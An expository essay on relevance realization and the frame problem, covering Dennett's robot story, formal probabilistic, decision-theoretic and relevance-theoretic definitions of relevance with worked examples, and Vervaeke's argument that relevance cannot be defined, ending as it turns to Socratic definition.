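# Relevance realization: how agents pick out relevant facts, and what this means for practical reasoning

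## The problem of picking out relevant facts

Relevance realization is the process by which an agent comes to treat some facts as mattering to what it is doing and ignores the rest. The term also refers to a theory of that process in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, which the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke of the University of Toronto and several co-authors have developed since the late 1990s. The theory addresses how agents usually attend to the few facts that matter, even though they know, or could find out, far more than they could ever think through. This problem became hard to overlook once researchers in artificial intelligence tried to build robots that could plan.

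In his 1984 paper *Cognitive Wheels*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the problem with a story about three robots. The first, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room, but the bomb is on the wagon too. R1 knows this but doesn't infer that moving the wagon will also move the bomb.

Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces both the intended effects and the side effects of its plans. In the same room, R1D1 proves that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off just after it starts to prove that the wheels will turn more times than the wagon has wheels. The third robot, R2D1, has a method for tagging each implication as relevant or irrelevant to the task, and it sits outside the door, doing nothing visible. When the designers shout at it to act, it replies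 that it is busy ignoring thousands of implications, putting each on a list as soon as it finds it irrelevant, and the bomb goes off again.

R1 considered too little and R1D1 too much. R2D1's method was flawed, not just slow, because it had to look at a fact to label it irrelevant, and its designers wanted to avoid looking at all the facts. Dennett borrows a related point from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In a classical logical system, adding axioms permits further conclusions but never removes any. If the designers add axioms about relevance, the system still produces all the useless theorems, along with new theorems about how useless they are. The robot needs to be a system that, in Dennett's words, "genuinely ignores most of what it knows", and to work with a well-chosen portion of its knowledge without going through the whole to choose it. The relevance problem is how a limited agent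 can find the facts that matter without examining all the others.

People face the same problem, although they rarely notice it. Dennett gives the example of making a midnight snack of turkey, bread, mayonnaise and beer. To make it, he must in some sense know that beer in the glass is no longer in the bottle, that mayonnaise does not dissolve knives, and that the turkey will move with the plate when he carries it to his chair. He does not consciously think about any of this. But he would have acted differently if someone had told him that the turkey was poisoned or the plate was dirty, so his behaviour depends on a great deal of information that he never reviews.

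More or better knowledge would not remove the difficulty. Dennett supposes that R1D1 knows the probabilities perfectly: 0.7864 that the wheels will make an audible noise, 0.999996 that there will be no live elephants in the room, and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to pick out the fact about the bomb from all the others before the bomb explodes. Dennett therefore denies that this is the old problem of induction, the question of what past experience entitles anyone to expect. An agent could have solved that problem completely and still fail to use the right piece of knowledge in time.

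### The narrow frame problem and the broad one

Dennett called all this the frame problem, and the name has caused some confusion because it already had a more exact meaning. The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced it in 1969 for the difficulty of stating in logic what an action changes without also having to state everything it leaves unchanged.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, Murray Shanahan illustrates the difficulty with two rules. After someone paints an object, it has the new colour, and after someone moves an object, it is in the new place. Suppose that a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden. Everyone would conclude that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't exclude the possibility that moving an object changes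 its colour. The obvious fix is to add "frame axioms", which state that moving an object does not affect its colour and that painting it does not affect its position. But most actions don't change most properties, so a description with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N of these axioms, or nearly 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

Logicians instead wanted a single default rule that a property stays as it was unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule, because a default has to give way when an exception turns up, and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz describes how researchers solved this problem. In 1980 Raymond Reiter proposed a logic that allows default rules. For example, if Alice was in the room before Bob came in, and nothing that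 can be derived contradicts her still being there, we can conclude that she is still there. For years nobody tested the proposal on a worked example. A rival approach by McCarthy, which looked for the interpretation of the facts with the fewest abnormal events, ran into a counterexample from two researchers at Yale, in which someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. McCarthy's formalism allowed an interpretation in which the gun mysteriously became unloaded and Fred lived. The setback cast doubt on Reiter's idea as well, though the counterexample did not use his rule. In 1987 other researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already worked with rules much like Reiter's, and the software that grew out of this connection made his solution usable.

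In an entry last revised in 2016, Shanahan judges the narrow problem "more-or-less solved", with several solutions that are good enough for logic-based AI research. McCarthy had already called it essentially solved in *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), where he also asked that the general problem be given a different name. That was a reasonable request, and "relevance problem" is a suitable name.

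The solution in logic leaves the broad problem unsolved. A robot can use a default rule to determine what it may assume once it has worked out what its action changes, but the rule does not specify where to look for those changes. In Shanahan's example, a robot takes a cup from a cupboard and must update its beliefs. The cup has moved and the room temperature has not, but if there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon has moved too. One practical policy, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, is to revise only the beliefs that the action directly concerns. This saves a great deal of computation, but the robot misses the spoon, just as R1 missed the bomb.

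Telling the robot to check only the relevant facts does not solve the problem, because which facts are relevant depends on what the robot is doing. When it is making tea, it matters that the cup can now be filled, but when it is cleaning the cupboard, the bare patch of shelf where the cup stood matters instead. Fast retrieval does not solve the problem either. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, as Shanahan observes, but only after someone has decided to look up those two words.

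Philosophers disagree about how closely the two problems are related. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, defines the frame problem in the broad sense, as the difficulty of explaining how "non-magical systems" think and act with sensitivity to what is relevant in context. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, considers the wider philosophical objections only superficially related to the technical annoyance that gave them their name. Lormand has a point about the history, since one can solve the logical problem without solving the broad one. But the broad question does not depend on its origin, because R2D1 would still fail to act even if McCarthy and Hayes had never written about the logical problem.

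### Search, ill-defined problems and large worlds

A faster robot would have had little more chance of saving the battery. The standard picture of problem solving, which goes back to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, helps explain why. In *Relevance, Meaning and the Cognitive Science of Wisdom*, Vervaeke and Ferraro (2013) describe it in four parts: an initial state, a goal state, a set of operators (moves from one state to another), and constraints on those moves. Together these make up a problem space, and a solution is a path through it from the initial state to the goal state.

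An agent planning many steps ahead usually has too many possible paths to check them all. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are ten billion paths, and a machine that checks a million paths a second needs almost three hours to get through them. With twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ paths, and the same machine needs about three million years. If there are b options at each of d steps, there are bᵈ paths, so each further step multiplies the work by b. This growth is known as combinatorial explosion. Even a machine a thousand times faster could handle only three more steps in the same time when each step has ten options. An agent that copes with so many paths leaves nearly all of them unexplored, so how well it does depends on which ones it leaves out.

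Much of the saving comes from how the agent sets up the problem before searching. Vervaeke and Ferraro give the example of a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, where the task is to find out whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjoining squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. People who treat this as a matter of arrangement try one layout after another, fail each time, and cannot prove that the next attempt will fail too. The colours of the squares show that no covering exists. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the two missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. The colours are visible from the start, but most people leave them out when they first set up the problem. Settling what the problem is, including its goal, the options and the features to consider, is called framing.

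The chessboard is still an easy case because the problem is well-defined, with the board, the dominoes and the test of success all given. Most problems outside puzzle books are ill-defined, meaning that their goal, options or limits are not given in advance. Vervaeke and Ferraro use the example of their own task, writing a good chapter for a scholarly book. The initial state is a blank page and the goal is a good chapter, but good chapters share no feature that a writer could aim at. The known constraints (keep to the word limit, do not plagiarise) mostly rule things out without suggesting what to write. There is no problem space to search until the writer makes the vague intention more specific.

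In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage drew a related distinction between small and large worlds. In a small world, someone has listed all the possible states, acts and outcomes in advance. In a large world, no such list exists. A puzzle of McCarthy's, retold by Dennett, shows how easily people move between the two. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A perverse solver suggests walking half a mile upstream to a bridge. Told that there is no bridge, he proposes a helicopter, and when shown the intended answer, he objects that the boat might leak. The puzzle's wording rules out none of these possibilities. Ordinary solvers treat the puzzle as a small world without being told to, but people at a real river would be foolish not to look for a bridge.

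In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) base their argument on this distinction. An algorithm is a finite set of exact rules that a computer could carry out. They argue that it always operates in a small world, because its rules fix in advance what can count as a state or a move. Organisms live in a large world and have to define a small one within it before they can apply any rules. They conclude that this first step cannot itself be an algorithm, which is disputed. But it is hard to deny that whoever draws up the list for a small world has already made most of the decisions about relevance.

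A fixed test for making those decisions would normally consist of necessary and sufficient conditions. A condition is necessary for belonging to a kind if every member meets it, and sufficient if everything that meets it is a member. For example, divisibility by two is both necessary and sufficient for a whole number to be even. Jaeger and colleagues, following Vervaeke's earlier work, deny that relevance has such conditions, arguing that relevant facts share no general property. But even if they are wrong and R2D1's designers had a perfect definition, the robot could sort any fact correctly and still be sitting outside the door, applying the definition to one fact after another. Being able to define relevance does not guarantee finding the relevant facts in time.

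### The theory and its two questions

Vervaeke and Ferraro trace relevance realization to work by Vervaeke in 1997, the year in which, according to his curriculum vitae, he completed a doctorate in philosophy at Toronto with a thesis titled "The Naturalistic Imperative in Cognitive Science". The main statement of the theory is Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards's *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, published online in 2009 and in print in 2012. They argued that the need to explain relevance realization arises throughout cognitive science, and offered what they called "the beginnings of a theory". Its central mechanism is opponent processing, a shifting balance between processes that pull in opposite directions. The 2013 chapter with Leonardo Ferraro applied the theory to insight and wisdom, on the view that a foolish person often has the facts but fails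 to see which of them matter. Jaeger and colleagues, including Vervaeke, then extended it from human thought to all living things, even bacteria, and tied it to the goals an organism has because it must keep itself alive. In engineering, *Realize What Matters* (2026) turns the 2012 theory into computational principles for organising large bodies of information.

How much the theory achieves depends partly on whether agents can recognise relevant facts without a definition of relevance. In one sense they clearly can, since people pick out the facts they need to make a midnight snack, and none of them could define relevance. But a person may follow a rule without being able to state it, as speakers do with the grammar of their own language. A defender of the theory therefore needs some reason besides the snack example to think that no rule is at work.

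The other question is what the theory adds to an account of action. On a familiar view, agents do what makes sense given their beliefs and desires. R1 believed that the bomb was on the wagon and wanted its battery intact, but it still pulled the wagon out. The bomb's position was a reason against pulling the wagon, meaning a fact that counts against an action whether or not the agent notices it. But it never became a consideration, meaning a fact that the agent takes into account in deciding. An account of action that starts from the agent's considerations leaves out the earlier stage, where R1 went wrong. Relevance realization is meant to cover that stage.

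Relevance realization can explain how agents pick out relevant facts only if it is more than a new name for that ability. Dennett complained that, as psychology, the logical systems of the 1980s might amount to no more than the statement that people jump to conclusions and ignore things, and "we already know we do that". Vervaeke and Ferraro describe relevance realization as the ability to ignore information usefully and in a way that is sensitive to context. So far, this also describes what people do without explaining how they do it. To answer Dennett's complaint, they and their colleagues need to identify a process that would bring the position of the bomb to the attention of Dennett's robot and leave out the colour of the walls, without first examining both.

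## Whether relevance can be defined

Vervaeke and colleagues look for a process because they think relevance itself has no definition that a science could use. But probability theory, decision theory and linguistics have exact definitions of relevance. These definitions differ on which facts are relevant, and anyone who thinks relevance is indefinable has to explain what is wrong with them.

### Changing a probability

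The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the standard probabilistic definition in his *Treatise on Probability* of 1921, and the philosopher Rudolf Carnap developed it further in 1950. Let h be a hypothesis, k what the agent already knows, and e a new piece of evidence. Then e is relevant to h, given k, if and only if

P(h | e and k) ≠ P(h | k),

where P(h | k) stands for the probability of h given k. Relevant evidence may either raise or lower the probability of h. If the probability stays the same, e is irrelevant.

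Suppose the probability of rain today is 0.3, and a forecaster predicts rain on 80% of wet days and 20% of dry days. The forecaster then predicts rain on 38% of all days (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38). On 24% of all days, the forecaster predicts rain and it rains (0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24). After a forecast of rain, the probability of rain is therefore 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. Since this differs from 0.3, the forecast is relevant to whether it will rain.

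Whether a fact is relevant depends on the background knowledge k. If two newspapers print the same forecast, whichever one the agent reads first is relevant, because it raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.63. The other is then irrelevant, because it leaves the probability at 0.63.

Keynes saw that evidence can count as irrelevant as a whole even when its parts matter. A weather report may mention a falling barometer, which makes rain more likely, and a change of wind, which makes it less likely. If the two cancel out exactly, the report does not change the probability of rain. Keynes therefore considered a stricter test, on which evidence e is irrelevant to a hypothesis h only if neither e nor anything that follows from e changes the probability of h.

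Almost everything counts as relevant under the stricter test. "The walls are blue" implies "the walls are blue or it will rain", because a statement implies any "or" statement that contains it. If the chance of rain is 0.3 and the walls have an even chance of being blue, whatever the weather, the "or" statement has a probability of 0.65. Learning that it is true raises the probability of rain to 0.3 / 0.65, or about 0.46, so the colour of the walls would be relevant to the weather under this test. The simpler definition avoids this result but sometimes counts a mixed report as irrelevant.

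### Changing a choice

Evidence can change a probability that makes no difference to what anyone should do. In decision theory, a fact is relevant if learning it could change which act is best. The value of a source of information is the average amount an agent gains by consulting it before choosing:

V = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E(u | a, e) − maxₐ E(u | a).

Here e runs over the messages the source might give, and a over the available acts. E(u | a, e) is the average yield of act a once the agent has learned e, and "max" selects the act with the highest average.

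Suppose that taking an umbrella yields 6 in any weather, because it keeps the agent dry but is a nuisance to carry. Going without yields 10 on a dry day and 0 in rain. If the probability of rain is p, going without yields 10 × (1 − p) on average, so taking the umbrella is better only when p is above 0.4. With no further information, p is 0.3, so the agent does best to leave the umbrella at home, for an average yield of 7.

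The example can now include two sources of information, the forecast and a weak natural sign of rain. Swallows fly low on 55% of wet days and 45% of dry days.

| What the agent learns | How often | Probability of rain | Average yield without umbrella | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.30 | 7.0 | Go without |
| Forecast of rain | 38% | 0.63 | 3.7 | Take umbrella |
| No forecast of rain | 62% | 0.10 | 9.0 | Go without |
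| Swallows fly low | 48% | 0.34 | 6.6 | Go without |
| Swallows do not fly low | 52% | 0.26 | 7.4 | Go without |

An agent who follows the forecast takes the umbrella on 38% of days, for a yield of 6, and goes without on the other 62%, for an average of about 9.03. The overall average is 7.88, so the forecast is worth 0.88. The swallows shift the probability of rain, which makes them relevant in Keynes's sense. But they never raise it above 0.4, so the agent leaves the umbrella at home whatever the birds do, and observing them adds nothing to the average yield.

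Relevance depends on the yields as well as the evidence. If a lighter umbrella yields 6.8 instead of 6, the agent should take it whenever the probability of rain is above 0.32. Seeing swallows fly low would now change the agent's choice, so watching them is worth about 0.11, although neither the birds nor the weather has changed.

The decision-theoretic definition gives the right answers in Dennett's story of the robots. Learning that the bomb is on the wagon changes which act is best, but learning the colour of the walls does not. Keynes's definition is less helpful because it relates evidence to one hypothesis at a time, and the robot could ask about countless hypotheses. For example, the number of times the wheels turn is relevant to how much noise they make.

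American courts combine the two ideas. Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes some fact more or less probable and that fact is of consequence in deciding the case. Judges apply this definition to evidence as different as fingerprints, bank statements and witnesses' memories.

One refinement excludes irrelevant additions to a relevant fact. Learning that the bomb is on the wagon *and* that the walls are blue would also change the robot's best act, but only because of the bomb. Yablo writes in *Relevance without Minimality* that philosophers who ask what contributes to an outcome usually want something wholly helpful, with nothing idle added. In this case, we can simply remove the part about the walls and check whether the rest still changes the choice.

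*Relevance as difference-making* generalises the idea behind such checks to any relation. Suppose that *a* stands in some relation to *b*. Then *a* is relevant if the relation could fail to hold with something else in place of *a*. For instance, the premises of a valid argument are relevant to its conclusion if replacing them with arbitrary other premises could make the argument invalid.

### Facts that matter only together

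An agent that tests facts for relevance one at a time can discard facts that are relevant only in combination. Suppose a lamp lights only when one of its two switches is up and the other is down. Each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, so the probability that the lamp is on is 0.5. Learning the position of either switch alone leaves that probability at 0.5, but an agent that learns both positions knows whether the lamp is on.

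Suppose an agent wins 10 for guessing correctly whether the lamp is on. With no information, it wins 5 on average. Knowing the position of either switch alone leaves the average at 5, and knowing both raises it to 10. Information about either switch is therefore worth nothing by itself, but information about both is worth 5.

The same thing can happen with larger groups. If a lamp has 20 switches and lights when an odd number of them are up, knowing the positions of 19 still leaves the probability that it is lit at 0.5. An agent who doesn't know which facts belong together would have 1,048,575 possible groups to check among just 20 facts.

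Weak evidence can also add up. Two independent signs of rain, each as weak as the swallows, raise its probability from 0.3 to 0.39, which is still too low to justify taking the original umbrella. A third such sign raises it to 0.44, which is high enough. An agent who discarded each sign as worthless would therefore get wet more often than necessary.

This doesn't make the definitions inconsistent. The position of the right switch is irrelevant when the agent knows nothing about the left one, and decisive once the agent knows the left one's position. But it does undermine the plan of the robot R2D1, which tried to label each implication as relevant or irrelevant before acting, because whether a fact is relevant can depend on which other facts the robot is already considering.

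### Effects and effort

Keynes's definition and the decision-theoretic one both leave out the effort of thinking. The linguist Deirdre Wilson and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber made it part of the definition in relevance theory, their account of how people understand one another, which they first set out in a 1986 book. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) defines the relevance of an input, such as a sight, an utterance or a memory, to a particular person at a particular time. Other things being equal, relevance rises with the positive cognitive effects of processing the input and falls with the effort required.

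A positive cognitive effect is a worthwhile difference to the person's picture of the world, such as a true conclusion. The most important kind is a contextual implication, which follows from the input and the person's existing beliefs together, but from neither alone. For example, a commuter who sees a train arrive, looks at a watch and remembers the timetable can conclude that the train is late. The sight of the train is more relevant if it is half an hour late than if it is one minute late, because the commuter may have to reorganise the whole day after a long delay, while little else follows from a short one.

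Wilson and Sperber illustrate both parts of the definition with a dinner invitation. Mary dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, and she rings her host to ask what is on the menu. The host could truthfully answer "meat", "chicken", or "either chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46". "Chicken" is more relevant than "meat", because it implies everything that "meat" implies and also bears on Mary's allergy. The third answer amounts to "chicken", since 7² − 3 is 46, but it is less relevant because Mary has to do the extra work of checking the sum. Keynes's definition cannot distinguish these two answers, because logically equivalent statements have the same effect on every probability.

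Relevance theory also includes a procedure for working out what a speaker means. The hearer tries interpretations in order of how easily they come to mind, and stops at the first one that is as relevant as the hearer expected. Unger and Buschmeier (2025), in *Conversational Implicatures*, apply the procedure to a short exchange and model it in a programming language for probabilistic logic. Peter asks Mary whether she wants coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energising drinks at this time of day. Peter knows of several such drinks, including cola and tea, but his question has just brought coffee to mind. So he first recalls that coffee is an energising drink and concludes that Mary doesn't want any, which answers his question. The facts about cola and tea stay in the background but may still influence what he offers her instead.

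With this procedure, Peter doesn't have to review everything he knows about drinks. But it works well only if the useful interpretation comes to mind early. Here, Peter's question has already made coffee the obvious candidate.

Counting effort also gives relevance theory a different subject from decision theory. As Unger and Buschmeier explain, a salient fact takes less effort to process, so if it has any useful effects, its salience makes it more relevant. A bomb in plain view is then more relevant to a robot than the same bomb hidden under a cloth. This makes sense as a measure of which inputs are worth attending to, but the bomb is an equally good reason not to move the wagon in both cases.

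The definition leaves some comparisons undecided. *Empirical Translation Process Research* (2023) points out that relevance theory has not developed measures of effort and effect.

As a first step towards measuring relevance, *Empirical Translation Process Research* suggests picturing it as a two-dimensional field. Wilson and Sperber deliberately chose a comparative notion. Researchers might count implications or time the processing, but they have no absolute scale for the strength of an implication or the level of attention. People can compare things without such a scale, as when they judge which of two objects is heavier without knowing either weight. But the definition can rank two inputs only when they have similar effects or take similar effort. It can't settle whether to read a contract's small print, which takes more effort than the summary and may also reveal more.

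Another question is how a mind could use the definition. *A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance* raises the question of how the mind can know, without carrying out two inferences, which will have greater effects.

*A case for the Cognitive principle of relevance* draws on the computer scientist John Holland's classifier systems, sets of if-then rules that compete to respond to an input. Rules that have led to success grow stronger, so the system relies on past results instead of calculating future effects. A mind may estimate relevance this way, but the method isn't part of the definition of relevance.

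The word "worthwhile" raises a more serious difficulty. Dennett's robot R1D1 drew many true conclusions from its observations and stored knowledge, all of which were contextual implications. If every true conclusion counts equally, the conclusion that the walls would keep their colour was as relevant as the conclusion that the bomb would move with the wagon, provided that both took similar effort. Wilson and Sperber say informally that a relevant input yields conclusions that matter to the person, but their definition then needs an account of what matters. The obvious place to look for one is the person's goals.

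Vervaeke and colleagues also find relevance theory incomplete and confused in places. For example, Wilson and Sperber equate maximising relevance with making the most efficient use of one's processing resources, but Vervaeke regards efficiency as only half of what an agent needs. *Ep. 30*, a listener's notes on one of his lectures, records the example of an organisation that has cut every spare post and has nobody to step in when someone falls ill. Similarly, an agent that attends only to what is most useful now may be badly prepared for a change in its circumstances. This is a fair objection to short-run efficiency. But Wilson and Sperber could count long-term benefits among the effects that make information relevant, and the objection would then be a reason to improve the definition of relevance rather than give up on defining it.

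### The argument against a theory of relevance

Vervaeke also has a more general argument, which would apply to any definition. Vervaeke and Ferraro state it briefly, and Lesser, in *The Relevance Problem*, quotes a longer version from Vervaeke's lectures. It has four steps:

1. Science depends on inductive generalisation: researchers study some members of a class and extend what they find to the others.
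2. This works only if the members share important properties (the class is homogeneous), if the kind of thing in the class does not keep changing (it is stable), and if the shared properties belong to the things themselves and not just to their relation to us (they are intrinsic).
3. The things that people find relevant do not meet these conditions.
4. There can therefore be no scientific theory of relevance.

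Gold meets the conditions, because what a chemist learns about one piece holds for the rest. Horses come close enough to meeting them for veterinary medicine to be possible. White things do not meet them, an example Vervaeke takes from John Stuart Mill. Studying a white sheet of paper teaches us nothing about a white marker pen except that it is white. Vervaeke and Ferraro add the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example that there is no science of things that happen on Tuesday, because those things have nothing else in common that would let a scientist predict the next one.

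In the lecture, Vervaeke argues that relevant things have no more in common than Tuesday's events do. He might find a pen, his knee or the date relevant, and they share nothing except that he finds them relevant. The pen may be irrelevant a minute later. Even oxygen, he says, is relevant only to someone who wants to go on living, and nothing could be relevant in a universe without living beings, because things are always relevant *to* someone or something.

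Vervaeke and Ferraro conclude that there can be a theory of how agents realize relevance, but not a theory of relevance itself. They compare relevance to fitness in evolution. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in the desert. Natural selection explains how organisms with very different traits come to suit their surroundings, so Darwin did not need to find a trait that all fit organisms share. Jaeger and colleagues add that fitness and relevance are both comparative. One organism is fitter than another in a given environment, and some features of a situation are more relevant than others.

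A commenter in *Episode 30*, a forum discussion of the lectures, explains the analogy's appeal well. Darwin could have tried to define fitness by completing the sentence "to be fit is to be ..." with a word like "tall". Instead, his theory describes a process of variation and selection. A theory of relevance realization could likewise succeed without a definition of that form, if it identifies a process that does for attention what variation and selection do for organisms.

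### Testing the premises

The premise about homogeneity is too strong if it requires the members of a class to be physically alike. Coins, banknotes, shells and entries in a bank's computer share no physical property that makes them money, but economists generalise about money all the time. According to Gresham's law, people spend debased coins and keep good ones when both have the same legal value. Fodor used this law in 1974 to argue that a science can generalise over things that have nothing physical in common. All forms of money share a role, unlike Tuesday's events. Relevant facts also share a role, because on the decision-theoretic definition all of them can change which act is best.

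Vervaeke's lecture uses money as an example of something that depends on our attitudes. The commenter in *Episode 30* asks whether economics would then fail to be a science, and also objects that gold is less uniform than it seems, since its atoms can be different isotopes and in different states of excitation. The objection about gold is weaker, because all gold atoms have 79 protons, and that explains much of how gold behaves.

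Vervaeke allows a stable class to gain and lose individual members, as the class of horses does. He worries about a change in the *kind* of thing that belongs to the class, which he thinks leads to equivocation. His example is the word "gravity", which used to mean seriousness and now also names a physical attraction. But the meaning of "gravity" changed, whereas "relevant" means the same as before when a pen stops being relevant. Under the same formula, the swallows were irrelevant at first and became relevant when the umbrella became lighter.

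The demand for intrinsic properties would rule out a good deal of science. Chocolate can poison a dog in amounts that a person eats without harm, so being poisonous is a relation between a substance, a dose and an animal, and toxicologists study it by specifying all three. Relevance is always relevance to someone, which is a good reason to include the agent in the definition. Decision theorists do this by including the agent's probabilities, options and yields.

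The proponents of relevance realization also describe relevance in relational terms. Vervaeke and Ferraro distinguish importance, which is how information bears on a person's goals, from co-relevance, which is how pieces of information belong together. They also discuss a person's need to be relevant to others. Jaeger and colleagues say that a feature's relevance depends on the organism's goals and on how the situation promotes or impedes them. *Realize What Matters* treats relevance as dependent on the task. These are general statements of what makes something relevant, though they are less exact than the decision-theoretic definition. It is hard to see how the proponents could make them and also hold that nothing general is true of relevance.

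Vervaeke and Ferraro write that there is no theory of fitness, but philosophers of biology do define it, so the comparison with fitness does not settle the matter in their favour either. In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed that fitness is a propensity, roughly the average number of offspring that an organism is disposed to leave in its environment. An organism can have this propensity without leaving any offspring, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. A very fit animal can die young in a lightning strike, for example, so "the fittest survive" means more than that the survivors survive.

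Fitness supports exact generalisations even though fit organisms have no trait in common. Suppose that two types of a bacterium each make up half of a population, and that one leaves 1.1 descendants on average for every 1.0 that the other leaves. The fitter type will make up 1.1 / 2.1, or 52.4%, of the next generation, whether its advantage lies in finding food or in resisting a toxin. Decision theory has comparable results about relevance. For example, free information never has a negative value for an agent who reasons correctly from it, whatever the information is about, because the agent can always choose as before.

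The propensity definition also has problems, which give Vervaeke's side some support. Suppose one type of insect lives for a year and always leaves two offspring. A rival type leaves four in a good year and none in a bad one, and good and bad years are equally likely. Both types average two offspring, but the first bad year wipes out the rival. Biologists therefore have to consider variation as well as the average, and philosophers disagree about whether any single formula covers every case. Perhaps no single formula covers every case of relevance either, but a definition that needs adjusting for different cases is still very different from no definition.

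### What the definitions take for granted

Vervaeke and his co-authors have a better reply. They argue that an agent can use any of these definitions only after someone has decided what to consider. To apply Keynes's definition, an agent needs a hypothesis. To calculate the value of information, the agent also needs a list of acts and a yield for each outcome. In the umbrella example, somebody had already decided that there were two possible acts, that the weather would be either wet or dry, and that nothing else affected the yields.

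Suppose the agent sees a notice that a bus leaves in five minutes, and that taking it would yield 8 in any weather. The notice does not affect the probability of rain or the yield of walking with or without an umbrella, so it has no value as long as those are the only options on the list. If the agent adds the bus to the list, the bus becomes the best choice, since 8 is more than the 7 expected from walking without an umbrella. The formula assigned no value to the most useful fact of the morning because the agent had left out the bus, and the agent could not have detected that omission from the formula.

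Explanations also depend on a prior choice of alternatives. *Relevance relations for the concept of reproducibility* retells a story that the philosopher Alan Garfinkel used to make this point. When a priest asked the imprisoned robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, Sutton replied, "that's where the money is". The priest wanted to know why Sutton robbed banks instead of living honestly, but Sutton explained why he robbed banks instead of petrol stations or grocery stores. The location of the money is relevant to Sutton's question but hardly to the priest's. After a fatal road accident, a physician may give the cause as bleeding, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake, and a town planner as the tall shrubs at the bend. All four may be right, since each compares what happened with different alternatives.

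Even the courts' definition of relevance depends on an earlier selection. Under Rule 401, evidence must bear on a fact that is of consequence to the case, but the rule does not list those facts. Judges have to get them from the applicable law and what the parties dispute. Similarly, an agent can use probability theory and decision theory to work out which facts are relevant only after it has marked out a small world.

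This reply shows that the definitions cannot provide the framing, but they may still be adequate as definitions. "North of" has a clear meaning, even though nobody can say whether a town is to the north without a reference point.

Relevance can also be defined without relying on the agent's own list of options. In the 1990s Barbara Gorayska and Roger Lindsay proposed that something is relevant to a goal if it can be an essential element of some plan that would achieve the goal. Whether a plan would work depends on the world, so a wrench is relevant to mending a leaking tap even if the person with the leak has never heard of wrenches, and the notice about the bus is relevant even if the traveller never thinks of taking one. This fits the ordinary idea that people can overlook relevant facts, whereas a definition tied to the agent's own list implies that a traveller who never considered the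 bus overlooked nothing relevant.

Such a definition still needs a goal, and the reply is strongest where the goal is unsettled. When Vervaeke and Ferraro began writing a good chapter, they had not yet decided what would make it good. At that stage, there may have been no answer to whether a given example was relevant, and choosing to use it would have helped to settle what the chapter was about. The definitions can't be used to decide what is relevant in such a case. But this doesn't apply to Dennett's robots, which failed even though their goal was clear.

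### Three separate claims

"Relevance cannot be defined" can mean at least three things, and the arguments support them to very different degrees.

Relevant things almost certainly have no common feature that is independent of their relation to an agent and a task. A bomb's position, a bus timetable and an allergy to chicken can all be decisive, but nothing in their content distinguishes them from irrelevant facts. The formal definitions are compatible with this claim, since none of them mentions such a feature.

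The argument from Tuesday's events does not establish that the relation of being relevant has no definition. Things can stand in the same relation without resembling one another, as the examples of money, poison and fitness show. There may be no single best definition, because "relevant" can mean bearing on a hypothesis, bearing on a choice or being worth attention. Writers who use the word should therefore say which meaning they intend. The best evidence for a limit on defining relevance comes from cases where an agent's goals are unsettled, but these cases show only that a clear definition sometimes cannot be clearly applied. Philosophers similarly dispute whether moral principles can capture which facts are reasons.

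**There is no general method for finding relevant facts.** This claim matters most for the relevance problem, and it does not follow from either of the others. In a small enough world, a computer can calculate the value of every piece of information on a list, even if the items have no feature in common. Conversely, even a perfect definition would not have saved R2D1, and some clear definitions come with no general method at all. For example, a computer program halts on an input if it eventually stops running. That definition is clear, but work Alan Turing published in 1936 implies that no algorithm can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

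Turing proved his result, but the argument about homogeneous classes does not prove anything comparable about relevance. An argument against a general method needs other premises, such as that any rule for selecting facts would need a further rule for when to apply it. Vervaeke and his co-authors could therefore accept the decision-theoretic definition without giving up their project.

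## Recognising what is relevant without being able to define it

Most people who cross a road or make a sandwich attend to the right facts, but hardly any of them could define relevance. Someone might object that these people don't recognise relevant facts if they can't say what makes a fact relevant. The objection depends on the principle that anyone who recognises an F must be able to say what makes something an F. Socrates seems to rely on this principle in several of Plato's early dialogues.

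### The demand for a definition

In the *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his father for murder and says that doing so is pious. As Cohen recounts in *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro knows enough about piety to be sure that he is not acting impiously, so he asks Euthyphro what piety is.

When Socrates asks what piety is, he does not accept an example as an answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Shorter Ethical Works*, he wants a feature that all pious acts and nothing else have, and that explains why those acts are pious. Even if all the gods love exactly the pious acts, "what all the gods love" fails as a definition because it doesn't explain what makes the acts pious. Similarly, even if triangles were the only figures that delighted geometers, they would be triangles because they have three straight sides.

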